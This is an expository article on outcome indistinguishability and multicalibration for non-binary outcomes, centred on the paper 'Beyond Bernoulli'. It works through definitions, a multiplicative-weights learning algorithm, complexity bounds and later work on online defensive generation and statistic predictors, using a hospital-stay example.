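# "Beyond Bernoulli": outcome indistinguishability for outcomes that are not yes-or-no

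## Outcome indistinguishability for yes-or-no outcomes

Outcome indistinguishability (OI) is a standard for judging algorithms that predict outcomes for individual people. A predictor meets it if no test from a chosen family can tell outcomes sampled from its predictions apart from the outcomes that really occurred. The first version, from 2021, covered only yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient survives for five years. *Beyond Bernoulli* (2022), by Cynthia Dwork, Michael P. Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy N. Rothblum and Gal Yona, extended it to outcomes with many possible values, such as counts and measurements. (A Bernoulli variable has only two possible values, like a coin flip.) The paper contains definitions, theorems and a learning algorithm, but no experiments.

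*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which Rothblum wrote with three others, introduced multicalibration, a fairness condition that later turned out to be nearly the same thing as OI. It appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2018. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020), by the same five people who wrote the 2022 paper, then defined OI for the binary case and was presented at the theory conference STOC in 2021. Rothblum's overview for the cryptography conference Eurocrypt in 2023, *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, traces this research to older work on indistinguishability in cryptography and complexity theory, and to work on algorithmic fairness. It starts from two worries about automated risk scores, that nobody knows what the numbers mean and that they may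 be much worse for some groups than for others.

### What a probability means for something that happens once

Suppose a program predicts that a cancer patient has a 70% chance of surviving five years. The patient will either survive or not, and nobody can rerun those five years to count how often the patient survives.

One natural reading is that 70% of patients of this type survive. That works if the program knows only a few coarse facts, such as the patient's age and the shape of the tumour, so that many patients share a type. It fails when the record includes genome-wide risk factors, because then every patient is the only one of their type. Another reading is that each person has a true probability, whether or not anyone can find it out. But outcomes give very little information about such probabilities. An analyst with a list of who lived and who died can't even tell whether the true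 probabilities were fractions or were all zeros and ones, meaning that every outcome was settled in advance.

Dwork and colleagues therefore sought probabilities that nobody can refute by looking at outcomes, instead of trying to recover the true ones. They took the meaning of "nobody can refute" from cryptography. Two sources of data are *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient algorithm answers "yes" about equally often whether it receives a sample from one source or the other. The sources may still differ greatly. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string of bits. Since there are far fewer keys than long strings, it can produce only a tiny fraction of those strings, yet no efficient algorithm can tell a good generator's strings from truly random ones.

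In that case a simple deterministic procedure stands in for randomness, whereas in OI a simple random model stands in for a world that may be deterministic. For example, half of all patients might be certain to survive and half certain to die, with no efficient algorithm able to guess from the records which are which much better than chance. Predicting 1/2 for everyone would then be wrong about every patient, since each one's true probability of survival is 0 or 1. But it would also be the best prediction anyone with limited computing power could make, and such an observer could not tell the real outcomes from fair coin flips.

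### The definition

*Nature*, written $D^*$, is the true joint distribution of individuals $X$ and their outcomes $Y^*$. A predictor $\tilde p$ gives each individual a probability that the outcome is "yes". The predictor's version of the world is the distribution $D(\tilde p)$. Each sample from it pairs a real individual $X$, drawn from the population, with a modelled outcome $\tilde Y$ in place of the real one. The modelled outcome is randomly drawn to be "yes" with probability $\tilde p(X)$ and "no" otherwise.

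A *distinguisher* $A$ is a test that takes an individual, an outcome and usually the prediction, and then accepts (outputs 1) or rejects (outputs 0). For a family $\mathcal{A}$ of distinguishers and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the predictor is outcome indistinguishable if every $A$ in the family satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr_{D^*}\big[A(X,Y^*;\tilde p(X))=1\big]-\Pr_{D(\tilde p)}\big[A(X,\tilde Y;\tilde p(X))=1\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon .$$

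The left-hand side is the *distinguishing advantage* of $A$. If a distinguisher accepts real outcomes 3% of the time, it should accept a good predictor's modelled outcomes about 3% of the time too, so a high acceptance rate is not a sign of a good predictor. The complexity theorist Oded Goldreich, in a comment on *Outcome Indistinguishability*, describes the basic form as ordinary computational indistinguishability restricted to pairs that agree on their first element, which means that the people are the same in both worlds and only their outcomes differ.

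Suppose half the patients are under 60 and 80% of them survive, while 40% of the older half survive. One predictor gives every patient a survival probability of 0.6. The distinguisher "accept if the patient survived" accepts 60% of both real and modelled outcomes, so its advantage is zero. The distinguisher "accept if the patient is under 60 and survived" accepts 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of real cases but only 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of modelled ones. Its advantage is 0.10, so the predictor fails if the tolerance is 0.05. A predictor that gives 0.8 to the younger patients and 0.4 to the older ones passes both distinguishers, but it may still fail a third that uses, say, a genetic marker.

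We cannot require indistinguishability against all possible tests, because a predictor that passed them all would have to match Nature almost exactly, in statistical distance. To see why, consider a family with one distinguisher for every subset $S$ of the population, which accepts if the person is in $S$ and the outcome is "yes". One of these subsets contains exactly the people whose predictions are too low, and another contains exactly those whose predictions are too high. If a predictor $\tilde p$ passes all these tests, so that neither of these two distinguishers has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then its average absolute error over the population is at most $2\varepsilon$.

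No bounded sample allows that without assumptions about Nature. Suppose each person's outcome was fixed in advance by a separate fair coin flip. One person's outcome then carries no information about anybody else's, so predicting well requires having already seen nearly everyone's. Rothblum notes that the number of observed outcomes needed to learn an OI predictor grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. This rate is very good for a family of a million distinguishers. But a family with one distinguisher for each subset of a population of $N$ people has $2^N$ members. The logarithm of $2^N$ is proportional to $N$, so the learner needs data on the scale of the whole population.

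OI therefore requires indistinguishability only against a limited family of distinguishers, typically those that use a bounded amount of computation. As a result, an OI predictor may be far from the truth, as the prediction of 1/2 for everybody was.

### How much of the predictor a distinguisher can see

The formula above gives the distinguisher access to the prediction for the sampled person. Dwork and colleagues also considered distinguishers with less or more access, and illustrated these options with a medical board that audits a survival predictor. The board receives patient files with five-year outcomes, either real or modelled.

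1. With *no access*, the board sees only the files and the outcomes.
2. With *sample access*, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the files.
3. With *oracle access*, it can ask for the prediction on any patient it likes, including invented ones.
4. With *code access*, it can read the program.

Even the step from no access to sample access lets a board detect more bad predictors. Suppose every patient's true chance is 1/2, and a predictor gives each patient either 0 or 1 at random. Averaged over any large group that is simple to describe, the predictions come to about 1/2, so a board without access to them can't tell modelled outcomes from real ones. Once the board sees the predictions, it can accept whenever the prediction is 1 and the patient survived, which happens in about a quarter of real cases and half of modelled ones.

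The larger difference is between sample access and oracle access. If circuits of size $s$ can implement the distinguishers, the first two levels always have an OI predictor of size about $s/\varepsilon^2$, however complicated Nature is. For oracle access, the known bound is $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, where $q$ is the number of queries a distinguisher may make. For code access, the size can grow doubly exponentially in a polynomial of $1/\varepsilon$.

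The 2021 paper has a proof that some blow-up of this kind is unavoidable under standard assumptions. The construction goes roughly like this. Split the population into groups, and let the outcomes in each group be the answers to a computational problem written into the individuals' data, with a harder problem in each successive group. The distinguisher for the first group solves the easy problem itself and checks the outcome. The distinguisher for the second group breaks its harder problem into several instances of the easy one and queries the predictor for the answers. Every later distinguisher leans on the group below in the same way. All of them stay cheap to run, but a predictor that fools them all has to be able to solve the hardest problem at the top. (The actual proof has to work harder than this, because OI guarantees answers that are right only on most inputs.)

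Dwork and colleagues used the problem of counting cliques, which are sets of $k$ points in a network that are all linked to one another. Computer scientists believe that counting them takes time that grows like $n^{\Omega(k)}$ for a network of $n$ points. If so, there is a Nature, and a family of distinguishers that run in roughly $d^3$ steps with roughly $d$ queries each, for which no predictor running much faster than $d^{\alpha k}$ is OI at $\varepsilon = 1/(100k)$. Here $d^2$ is the length of an individual's record and $\alpha$ is a constant. A second result needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems can be solved with a modest amount of memory but not by fast randomised algorithms. But it applies only at a much smaller $\varepsilon$, and nobody can sample efficiently from its Nature.

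Dwork and colleagues drew the political conclusion that people who audit risk scores, such as those used in criminal courts, should at least be able to query the algorithm, and not just see its past predictions. The theorems support the claim that queries make an auditor with a fixed amount of computation stronger in principle. They don't show how much an auditor would gain on a real risk score, since the proof builds the hard population for the purpose. The same paper also traces the extra power to being able to choose queries after seeing the case at hand. If auditors make all their queries beforehand and keep only a summary of fixed length, a larger family of sample-access distinguishers can match them.

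### Multicalibration

*Beyond Bernoulli* builds on the second level, sample access, which is closely related to a concept in the fairness literature. A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the people who receive a prediction of 0.7, about 70% have the outcome "yes", and likewise for every other value. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues pointed out that calibration gives people little protection. A lender can predict the same repayment probability for every member of a disadvantaged community, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These predictions are perfectly calibrated within the community, but they disadvantage every member who is a good credit risk.

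Accuracy on every subgroup would fix this, but it's unattainable from a small sample for the same reason as before. They compromise by asking for calibration within every group in a rich collection, such as all groups that a small decision tree can pick out from the data. These groups may overlap and need not involve race or sex. If somebody later finds a group that did better than predicted, the predictor is at fault if a simple rule could have picked out that group beforehand; otherwise, the group may just have been lucky.

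The 2022 paper has a convenient general formula. Replace the groups by a class $\mathcal{C}$ of functions $c$ that assign each individual, together with their prediction, a weight between 0 and 1. The predictor is $(\mathcal{C},\alpha)$-multicalibrated if for every $c$ in the class

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D^*}\big[c(X,\tilde p(X))\cdot(Y^*-\tilde p(X))\big]\Big|\le\alpha .$$

We recover the original version by setting $c$ to 1 for group members whose prediction is close to some value $v$, and to 0 for everyone else. This also requires rescaling $\alpha$, because the original measures the error within each such slice.

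In the survival example, let $c$ be 1 for patients under 60. The lazy predictor's violation is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10, exactly the advantage of the distinguisher that looked for young survivors. This is no accident. A distinguisher that accepts with probability $c$ when the outcome is "yes", and never otherwise, always has an advantage equal to the violation for $c$. In the other direction, a binary outcome leaves a distinguisher only two cases to respond to, and a short calculation gives its advantage as

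$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*(X)-\tilde p(X))\cdot\big(A(X,1;\tilde p(X))-A(X,0;\tilde p(X))\big)\big]\Big| ,$$

where $p^*$ is the true probability. That is the difference of two multicalibration expressions, one for each possible outcome. So if the class $\mathcal{C}$ contains both of those functions for every distinguisher, multicalibration at level $\alpha$ guarantees OI at level $2\alpha$.

Dwork and colleagues proved the equivalence for the original, group-based definition, with somewhat worse constants. The translation barely changes the amount of computation, so efficient distinguishers correspond to groups that are easy to identify. No-access OI similarly corresponds to multiaccuracy, which requires only that predictions be right on average within each group.

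### From a coin flip to a hospital stay

From here on, the example is predicting how many days a patient will spend in hospital instead of whether the patient survives.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of "yes" determines the whole distribution. If that probability is 0.7, the mean is 0.7, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, and a sample is "yes" with probability 0.7. A hospital stay of between 0 and 31 days has 32 possible values, so a full description takes 31 probabilities for each patient (the last one follows from the rest). A predictor that gives only the mean leaves nearly all of these probabilities undetermined. If it predicts five days, the patient might be certain to stay exactly five days, or might have an even chance of going home after one day and of staying for nine because of a complication. The mean is the same, but a distinguisher that accepts stays of a week or more never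 accepts in the first case and accepts half the time in the second.

The binary definition starts by resampling the outcome from the prediction, but a predicted mean stay of five days does not determine how to do this, because many distributions have that mean. This is why Dwork and colleagues say that the generalisation is "not simply a syntactic transformation". Either the predictor must supply a whole distribution for each patient, or the definition must specify which distribution with that mean the modelled stays should come from.

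## Models that predict the whole distribution of outcomes

### Generative OI

A *generative outcome model* $\mathcal M$ gives each individual $x$ a complete probability distribution $\mathcal M(x)$ over the possible outcomes, such as the 32 possible lengths of a hospital stay. There is then only one way to sample a modelled stay, so the binary definition carries over almost unchanged. Dwork and colleagues call the result *Generative OI*. It requires, for every distinguisher $A$ in the family $\mathcal A$,

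$$\Big|\Pr_{D^*}\big[A(X,Y^*;\mathcal M(X))=1\big]-\Pr_{D(\mathcal M)}\big[A(X,\tilde Y;\mathcal M(X))=1\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

where $D(\mathcal M)$ pairs a real individual $X$ with an outcome $\tilde Y$ drawn from $\mathcal M(X)$.

The distinguisher's third input is now the whole predicted distribution, which makes the requirement much stricter. For example, a distinguisher can accept whenever a patient's stay is above the 90th percentile of that patient's predicted distribution, so it accepts at most 10% of stays sampled from the model. If it accepts 25% of real stays, the model has underestimated the risk of long stays, and the distinguisher's advantage is at least 0.15.

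For any family of distinguishers, some model satisfies Generative OI. If $\mathcal M(x)$ is Nature's distribution of outcomes for each individual $x$, the two probabilities in the formula are the same and every advantage is zero. This argument doesn't show how to find such a model.

### Assuming a shape for the distribution

A common way to avoid writing out a whole distribution is to assume its shape. A *parametric family* turns a few numbers into a distribution, as the Gaussian family turns a mean and a variance into a bell curve. The predictor then supplies only the parameters $\tilde\theta(x)$ for each individual, and it satisfies *Parametric OI* if the model that samples from the corresponding distributions satisfies Generative OI. Binary OI is the special case in which the family is Bernoulli and the single parameter is the probability of "yes". The assumption restricts only the shape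 of each person's distribution and, unlike linear regression, lets the parameters vary in any way from one person to the next.

The true parameters pass every test if Nature's distributions belong to the family, but otherwise there may be no predictor that passes. Suppose a hospital models the length of patients' stays as Gaussian. Real stays are whole numbers of days, while a draw from a Gaussian is a whole number with probability 0, so a distinguisher that accepts only whole numbers has an advantage of 1 for any choice of means and variances.

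Rounding the draws to whole days fixes that problem, but the modelled distribution can still have the wrong shape. The earlier patients with an even chance of staying one day or nine have a mean stay of 5 days and a standard deviation of 4. A rounded bell curve with those parameters puts about 47% of stays at three to seven days, where no real stay falls. The predictor could instead give a random half of these patients a narrow curve around one day and the other half a narrow curve around nine. Like the earlier random predictions of 0 and 1, this works at best against distinguishers that aren't given the predictions. A distinguisher that is given them can accept whenever the stay is within a day of the predicted mean, which happens for nearly all modelled stays but only half of the real ones.

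### The learning algorithm

Without a trustworthy family, the learner has to build the distributions from data. Dwork and colleagues' algorithm takes a list of distinguishers, a tolerance $\varepsilon$, a step size $\eta$ and a sample of real individuals with their outcomes.

1. Start by giving every individual the same prior distribution, such as equal probability for every stay.
2. For each distinguisher, estimate the signed advantage $\varepsilon_A$, which is its acceptance rate on real outcomes minus its acceptance rate on modelled ones.
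3. If no $|\varepsilon_A|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, stop and return the model.
4. Otherwise pick a distinguisher with $|\varepsilon_A|>\varepsilon$. For each individual, multiply the probability of every outcome that it accepts by $e^{\eta}$ if $\varepsilon_A$ is positive, or by $e^{-\eta}$ if it is negative. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and go back to step 2.

The only operations the algorithm performs on a distribution are sampling from it in step 2 and reweighting it in step 4, so any representation that supports both will work. With 32 possible stays, a table of probabilities is enough. For a continuous outcome, the representation could be a program that computes the density, with numerical integration to do the rescaling.

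Step 4 changes the distribution of every possible individual, including people who are not in the data, so the algorithm cannot store all the new distributions. It stores the prior and a list of corrections, each consisting of a distinguisher and a sign. To make a prediction for a new patient, the program starts from the prior and applies the corrections in order. The order matters because each distinguisher takes the current distribution as input, so earlier corrections may change which stays it accepts for this patient.

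In a small example, the model gives each of four possible stays probability 0.25. A distinguisher accepts the two longest stays. Its acceptance rate is 0.7 on real outcomes and 0.5 on modelled ones, so $\varepsilon_A=0.2$. With $\eta=0.05$, the algorithm multiplies the probabilities of the two longest stays by $e^{0.05}\approx1.051$. After rescaling, their total probability is about 0.5125. The step is small because a large one might worsen the model's performance on other distinguishers. Without updates for other distinguishers, nine such steps would bring this one's advantage below 0.1.

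### Why the algorithm stops

Correcting the model for one distinguisher can still make it worse for another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The proof uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far a distribution $g$ is from a distribution $f$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f\,\|\,g)=\sum_y f(y)\ln\frac{f(y)}{g(y)} .$$

The divergence between two distributions is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Let $\varphi$ be the divergence of the model's distribution from Nature's, averaged over individuals. The learner can't compute $\varphi$ without knowing Nature's distribution, but every update provably lowers $\varphi$.

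Write $f^*$ for Nature's probabilities, $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the model's probabilities before and after the update, and $s$ for the sign of $\varepsilon_A$. Let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the distinguisher accepts outcome $y$ for individual $x$, given the current prediction, and 0 otherwise. The update is

$$m_1(x,y)=\frac{m_0(x,y)\,e^{s\eta A(x,y)}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y m_0(x,y)\,e^{s\eta A(x,y)} .$$

Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

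$$\varphi_0-\varphi_1=\mathbb E_X\Big[s\eta\sum_y f^*(X,y)A(X,y)-\ln Z(X)\Big].$$

Now $e^z\le1+z+z^2$ whenever $|z|\le1$, so $Z(x)\le1+s\eta\sum_y m_0(x,y)A(x,y)+\eta^2$. (Two lines of the published proof have a minus sign in place of the first plus sign after the 1, but the conclusion is right.) Since $\ln(1+u)\le u$, it follows that

$$\varphi_0-\varphi_1\;\ge\;s\eta\,\mathbb E_X\Big[\sum_y A(X,y)\big(f^*(X,y)-m_0(X,y)\big)\Big]-\eta^2\;=\;|\varepsilon_A|\,\eta-\eta^2 .$$

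The expectation is the signed advantage $\varepsilon_A$. With $\eta=\varepsilon/2$ and an advantage above $\varepsilon$, each update lowers $\varphi$ by at least $\varepsilon^2/4$. In the example with four stays, $\varphi$ must fall by at least 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.0075, and it actually falls by about 0.0097.

The divergence is never negative, and with a uniform prior over $|\mathcal Y|$ outcomes it starts at no more than $\ln|\mathcal Y|$, so there can be at most $4\ln|\mathcal Y|/\varepsilon^2$ updates. For 1,000 possible outcomes and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 2,760. The bound is proportional to the starting divergence, so a prior closer to Nature lowers it. If the prior gives zero probability to an outcome that can happen, the starting divergence is infinite, and multiplicative updates can't make that probability positive. For outcomes with no upper limit, the proof therefore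 needs a prior whose divergence from Nature is finite.

The algorithm may well stop while $\varphi$ is still large, because it stops as soon as it has no distinguisher left to learn from.

### What the algorithm costs

For a finite set of outcomes, the paper's Theorem 20 gives the following bounds, where $t_A$ is the time to run one distinguisher and $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors.

| Resource | Upper bound |
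|---|---|
| Real outcomes needed | $\tilde O\big(\log\lvert\mathcal Y\rvert\cdot\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^4\big)$ |
| Time to learn the model | $\tilde O\big(\lvert\mathcal Y\rvert\, t_A\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^6+\lvert\mathcal A\rvert\, t_A\log\lvert\mathcal Y\rvert/\varepsilon^4\big)$ |
| Time to generate one outcome | $\tilde O\big(\lvert\mathcal Y\rvert\, t_A\log\lvert\mathcal A\rvert/\varepsilon^2\big)$ |

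The first bound holds because the algorithm runs for about $\log|\mathcal Y|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and draws a fresh sample of about $\log|\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ outcomes in each. It needs new acceptance rates every round, even for real outcomes, because the distinguishers take the predictions as input, and the predictions change between rounds.

Distinguishers that don't take the predictions as input take less data and computation to satisfy. Their acceptance rates on real outcomes don't change during the run, so a single sample of size about $\log|\mathcal A|/\varepsilon^2$ is enough for all of it. The outcomes they accept also don't depend on earlier corrections, so the program can add up all the corrections for a patient and reweight the prior once, instead of once per correction.

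In the general case, the number of real outcomes needed grows only with the logarithm of $|\mathcal Y|$, but both running times grow with $|\mathcal Y|$ itself. This hardly matters for hospital stays. If the outcome is instead a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible outcomes, or about $10^{470}$. The natural logarithm of that number is about 1,082, so at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the algorithm would need at most about 433,000 updates. That many updates would be manageable, but rescaling the probabilities even once would mean summing over all $10^{470}$ texts.

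A cleverer algorithm of the same general kind probably won't remove this factor. Cryptographers have studied a closely related problem, in which a few bits about a secret leak out and a simulator must produce fake bits that pass for the real ones. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the secret corresponds to the individual and the leaked bits to the outcome. An outcome of $\ell$ bits has $2^\ell$ possible values. *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input* (Chen, Chung and Liao, 2018) proves that a simulator must be at least on the order of $2^\ell/\varepsilon^2$ times as complex as the distinguishers. The proof assumes that the simulator uses the distinguishers only as black boxes, by running them, and meets one further mild condition. Up to logarithmic factors, and for a fixed list of distinguishers, this bound matches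 the time to generate an outcome in Theorem 20.

Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, later showed that there is always a simulator of size about $t\,\ell/\varepsilon^2+2^\ell\cdot\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon,\ell)$ that fools all distinguishers of size $t$, even when these see the full predicted distribution. The number of outcomes, $2^\ell$, no longer multiplies the distinguisher size $t$ but appears in a separate, added term. This makes the simulator much smaller when the distinguishers are complicated and there are thousands of outcomes. It doesn't help for texts, where the $10^{470}$ possible outcomes make the simulator far too large either way.

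The small sample bound also depends on having a limited list of distinguishers. Full multicalibration of the predicted distributions is a much stronger requirement. Among the members of a group who receive the same predicted distribution, real outcomes must follow that distribution, and the number of possible predictions to check is enormous. For a collection $\mathcal C$ of groups, the 2023 paper gives a sample bound of about $\log|\mathcal C|+(1/\varepsilon)^{\ell}$, leaving out smaller factors, where $\ell$ is now the number of outcomes. For 32 possible stays and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second term is $10^{32}$. Hu and Vadhan proved that the size of a fully multicalibrated model must also grow exponentially with the number of outcomes in the worst case, even for a single very simple distinguisher. Generative OI against a modest list of distinguishers avoids this exponential growth because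 it requires far fewer checks.

### Fooling infinitely many tests

The learning time in Theorem 20 also grows in proportion to $|\mathcal A|$, because step 2 of the algorithm goes through the distinguishers one by one. Even simple families are too large for this. A decision tree of depth three contains up to seven yes-or-no questions, so with 100 questions to choose from there are about $100^7=10^{14}$ possible trees. The logarithm of that number is small, so the amount of data needed is not the problem here either.

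Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, found a way to handle infinite families without listing them. They work in an *online* setting, where cases arrive one at a time. In round $t$ the learner sees the features $x_t$ of a new case and outputs a distribution $\mu_t$ over outcomes, together with a vector $p_t$ of statistics of $\mu_t$ for the distinguishers to read. Then the real outcome $y_t$ arrives. There need not be any fixed Nature behind the data, and an adversary may even choose the outcomes. After $T$ rounds, the gap for a distinguisher $f$ is

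$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[f(x_t,p_t,y_t)\big]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{\tilde y_t\sim\mu_t}\big[f(x_t,p_t,\tilde y_t)\big]\Big| .$$

The goal is for this to grow more slowly than $T$, so that the average gap per round goes to zero. This guarantee applies to the sequence as a whole, so the predictions in any particular round may still be poor.

The first step is to reduce the problem to multicalibration. Suppose every distinguisher has the form $f(x,p,y)=h(x,p)^\top s(y)$, where $s(y)$ is a vector of numbers computed from the outcome, such as $y$ and $y^2$. If $p_t$ is the expected value of $s$ under $\mu_t$, then the gap is $\left|\sum_t\mathbb E[h(x_t,p_t)^\top(s(y_t)-p_t)]\right|$. This has the same form as in binary multicalibration, with vectors in place of single numbers. So the learner can first forecast the vector $p_t$ and then find a distribution $\mu_t$ under which $s$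 has that expected value.

The second step handles all the functions $h$ at once. They must belong to a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, a space of functions whose inner product is defined by a similarity measure called a kernel. In the simplest case, $h$ is any weighted combination of a fixed list of features. There are infinitely many combinations, but the gap for each is at most the size of its weights times the length of a single vector, the sum of all past forecast errors, each multiplied by the features of its case. If that vector stays short, no distinguisher with moderate weights has a large gap.

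To keep the vector of summed errors short, the learner uses *defensive forecasting*, which Vovk and others introduced in 2005. When a new error is added, the squared length of the vector grows by the squared length of the new error plus a cross term, which is positive if the new error points the same way as the old ones. The learner chooses its forecast so that the cross term cannot be positive, whatever the outcome. The squared length then grows by at most a constant per round, so after $T$ rounds the length is at most of order $\sqrt T$.

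With a yes-or-no outcome, a simple argument shows that such a forecast exists. Let $S(p)$ be the total of past errors, weighted by how similar each past case and forecast is to the present case with forecast $p$. The cross term is proportional to $S(p)(y-p)$. If $S(1)\ge0$, the learner forecasts 1, since $y-1$ can't be positive. If $S(0)\le0$, it forecasts 0. Otherwise $S$ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so if $S$ is continuous, it equals zero somewhere in between, and the learner forecasts that value. In many dimensions, finding a single such point can be computationally intractable. Farina and Perdomo instead let the learner draw its forecast at random from a distribution for which the cross term is not positive on average (up to a small error). Recent work on expected variational inequalities gives a fast way to find such a distribution.

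The resulting gap is at most $\|h\|\sqrt{2D^2GT}$, where $\|h\|$ measures the size of the distinguisher's weights, $D$ is the diameter of the set of possible statistics, and $G$ bounds the kernel. In general, no method can make the gap grow more slowly than $\sqrt T$, because chance alone would produce gaps of about that size even if the outcomes were random draws from the learner's own distributions.

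The paper claims a running time nearly linear in the number of rounds and polynomial in the dimension $d$. Its detailed analysis supports this when the kernel comes from a moderate number of explicit features, because the program can then keep a running total of past errors. For a general kernel, the program must revisit all earlier rounds in each new round, and the bound becomes roughly quadratic in the number of rounds.

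The type of outcome determines what the distinguishers may examine. If there are $d$ separate categories, they can examine the entire predicted distribution, as in Generative OI. Any function of a category is a weighted sum of $d$ indicators, so the form $h^\top s(y)$ does not itself restrict the distinguishers, though $h$ must still come from the chosen space. The method no longer has to list the distinguishers, but it still has to list the outcomes, and its running time is polynomial in $d$. It is therefore impractical for whole texts if each possible text counts as a category.

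When the outcome is a single number between −1 and 1, describing its full distribution could take infinitely many parameters. The distinguishers therefore use only a fixed number of moments, which are the averages of $y$, $y^2$, $y^3$ and so on, and depend on the outcome only through those powers. The learner outputs a distribution concentrated on a few points whose moments match its forecast. With suitable kernels, the moments are correct on average within every group that a decision tree of depth $r$ can define, but the bound grows like $n^r$ for $n$ yes-or-no features.

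For vectors of length at most 1, the distinguishers may examine the mean and the covariances, and again a distribution on a small number of points suffices. If they examine only the mean, the learner can pass every test in the family by putting all its probability on a single point, the forecast mean.

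## Models that predict only statistics such as the mean and variance

To plan its beds, a hospital may need only each patient's expected stay and some measure of spread, rather than 32 probabilities per patient. A learner can often find these more easily than a whole distribution. A statistic $\rho$ is a number or vector that depends only on the outcome distribution, such as the mean, median or variance, and $\rho\{F\}$ is its value for the distribution $F$. The learner outputs a *statistic predictor* $\tilde\rho$, which gives each individual $x$ an estimate $\tilde\rho(x)$ of the statistic for that individual's own distribution.

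Many distributions can fit the same prediction, so Dwork and colleagues consider every generative outcome model that agrees with the predictions. A model $\mathcal M$ is *individually consistent* with $\tilde\rho$ if $\rho\{\mathcal M(x)\}=\tilde\rho(x)$ for every individual $x$. If the predicted mean stay is five days, a consistent model could assign a certain stay of five days or an even chance of one day or nine. Distinguishers see the individual, the outcome and the predicted statistics, but not the model's full distribution.

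### Which consistent model?

*Existential OI* requires one individually consistent model $\mathcal M$ for which no $A$ in the family $\mathcal A$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ in telling $D(\mathcal M)$ from Nature.

*∀∃-OI* (read "for all, there exists") lets the model depend on the distinguisher. A predictor passes if, for every distinguisher $A$, some consistent model $\mathcal M_A$ produces outcomes that $A$ cannot tell apart from real ones. It therefore fails only if a single distinguisher can rule out every consistent model.

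*Oblivious OI* considers only *oblivious* distinguishers. A distinguisher is oblivious if, for each individual $x$ and prediction $\nu$, its probability of accepting an outcome drawn from any distribution $F$ depends only on the statistic $\rho\{F\}$. For example, when the statistic is the mean and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the test that accepts outcome $y$ with probability $y$ is oblivious, because its overall acceptance probability equals the mean. A test that accepts stays of a week or more is not oblivious to everything but the mean, because two distributions with the same mean can give such stays different probabilities. An oblivious test accepts equally often under all models consistent with the predicted statistics, so it doesn't matter which one we pick.

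Generative OI yields Existential OI. The learner computes the statistics of each $\mathcal M(x)$ from a generative model $\mathcal M$ and outputs them. The original model is consistent with these statistics by construction, and it fools the tests if it is Generative OI against distinguishers that compute the same statistics and then run the same tests. Existential OI implies ∀∃-OI, since the same model works for every test. ∀∃-OI implies Oblivious OI, because if one consistent model fools an oblivious test, every consistent model does.

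An example from the paper separates Existential OI from ∀∃-OI. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Nature's outcome is always at most 1/2, and half the time it is at most 1/4. The predicted mean is 1/2, and the two tests are "accept if $y\le1/2$" and "accept if $y\le1/4$".

- The model that always produces 1/2 has the right mean and fools the test at 1/2, since both acceptance rates are 1.
- The model that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability has the right mean and fools the test at 1/4, since both acceptance rates are 1/2.

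No model with mean 1/2 fools both tests exactly, because half of its outcomes would have to be at most 1/4 and the rest at most 1/2, and its mean would then be at most 3/8. By a similar calculation, any model with mean 1/2 gives at least one of the tests an advantage of 1/6 or more.

Neither threshold test is oblivious, so Oblivious OI against these two tests requires nothing, and even a predicted mean of 0 passes. That prediction fails ∀∃-OI, because outcomes with mean 0 are always 0, and the test at 1/4 would accept all of them instead of half. Oblivious OI is only useful if the family contains suitable oblivious tests. Here the test that accepts $y$ with probability $y$ would suffice. It accepts at most 3/8 of Nature's outcomes but half of those from any model with mean 1/2, so it refutes a predicted mean of 1/2 by itself.

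### Calibration for general statistics

Binary multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes, weighted by functions $c$ of the individual and the prediction. For a statistic with $d$ entries, Dwork and colleagues scale each entry to lie between −1 and 1, and let $c(x,\nu)$ be a vector whose entries have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The predictor is $(\mathcal C,\alpha)$-multicalibrated if every $c$ in $\mathcal C$ satisfies

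$$\Big|\,\mathbb E_X\big[\big\langle c(X,\tilde\rho(X)),\;\rho^*(X)-\tilde\rho(X)\big\rangle\big]\Big|\le\alpha ,$$

where $\rho^*(x)$ is the statistic of Nature's distribution for individual $x$, and the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results.

The true statistics always meet this condition, but it is hard to check because nobody observes $\rho^*(x)$. In the binary case, the outcome can stand in for the true probability because its expected value equals that probability. But a single stay alone gives no information about the variance of that patient's distribution.

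An auditor could instead pool the outcomes of everyone who received the same prediction and compute the statistic of the pool. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows with a simple example that this fails for the variance. Half of a group always has outcome 0 and the other half always has outcome 1. Every individual's variance is 0, but the pooled outcomes have variance 1/4, so even the true variances fail the check. If the check covers each half as well as the whole group, no other predictor of variance alone can pass it either. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing on each half requires predicting 0 for everyone, and passing on the whole group then requires predicting 1/4.

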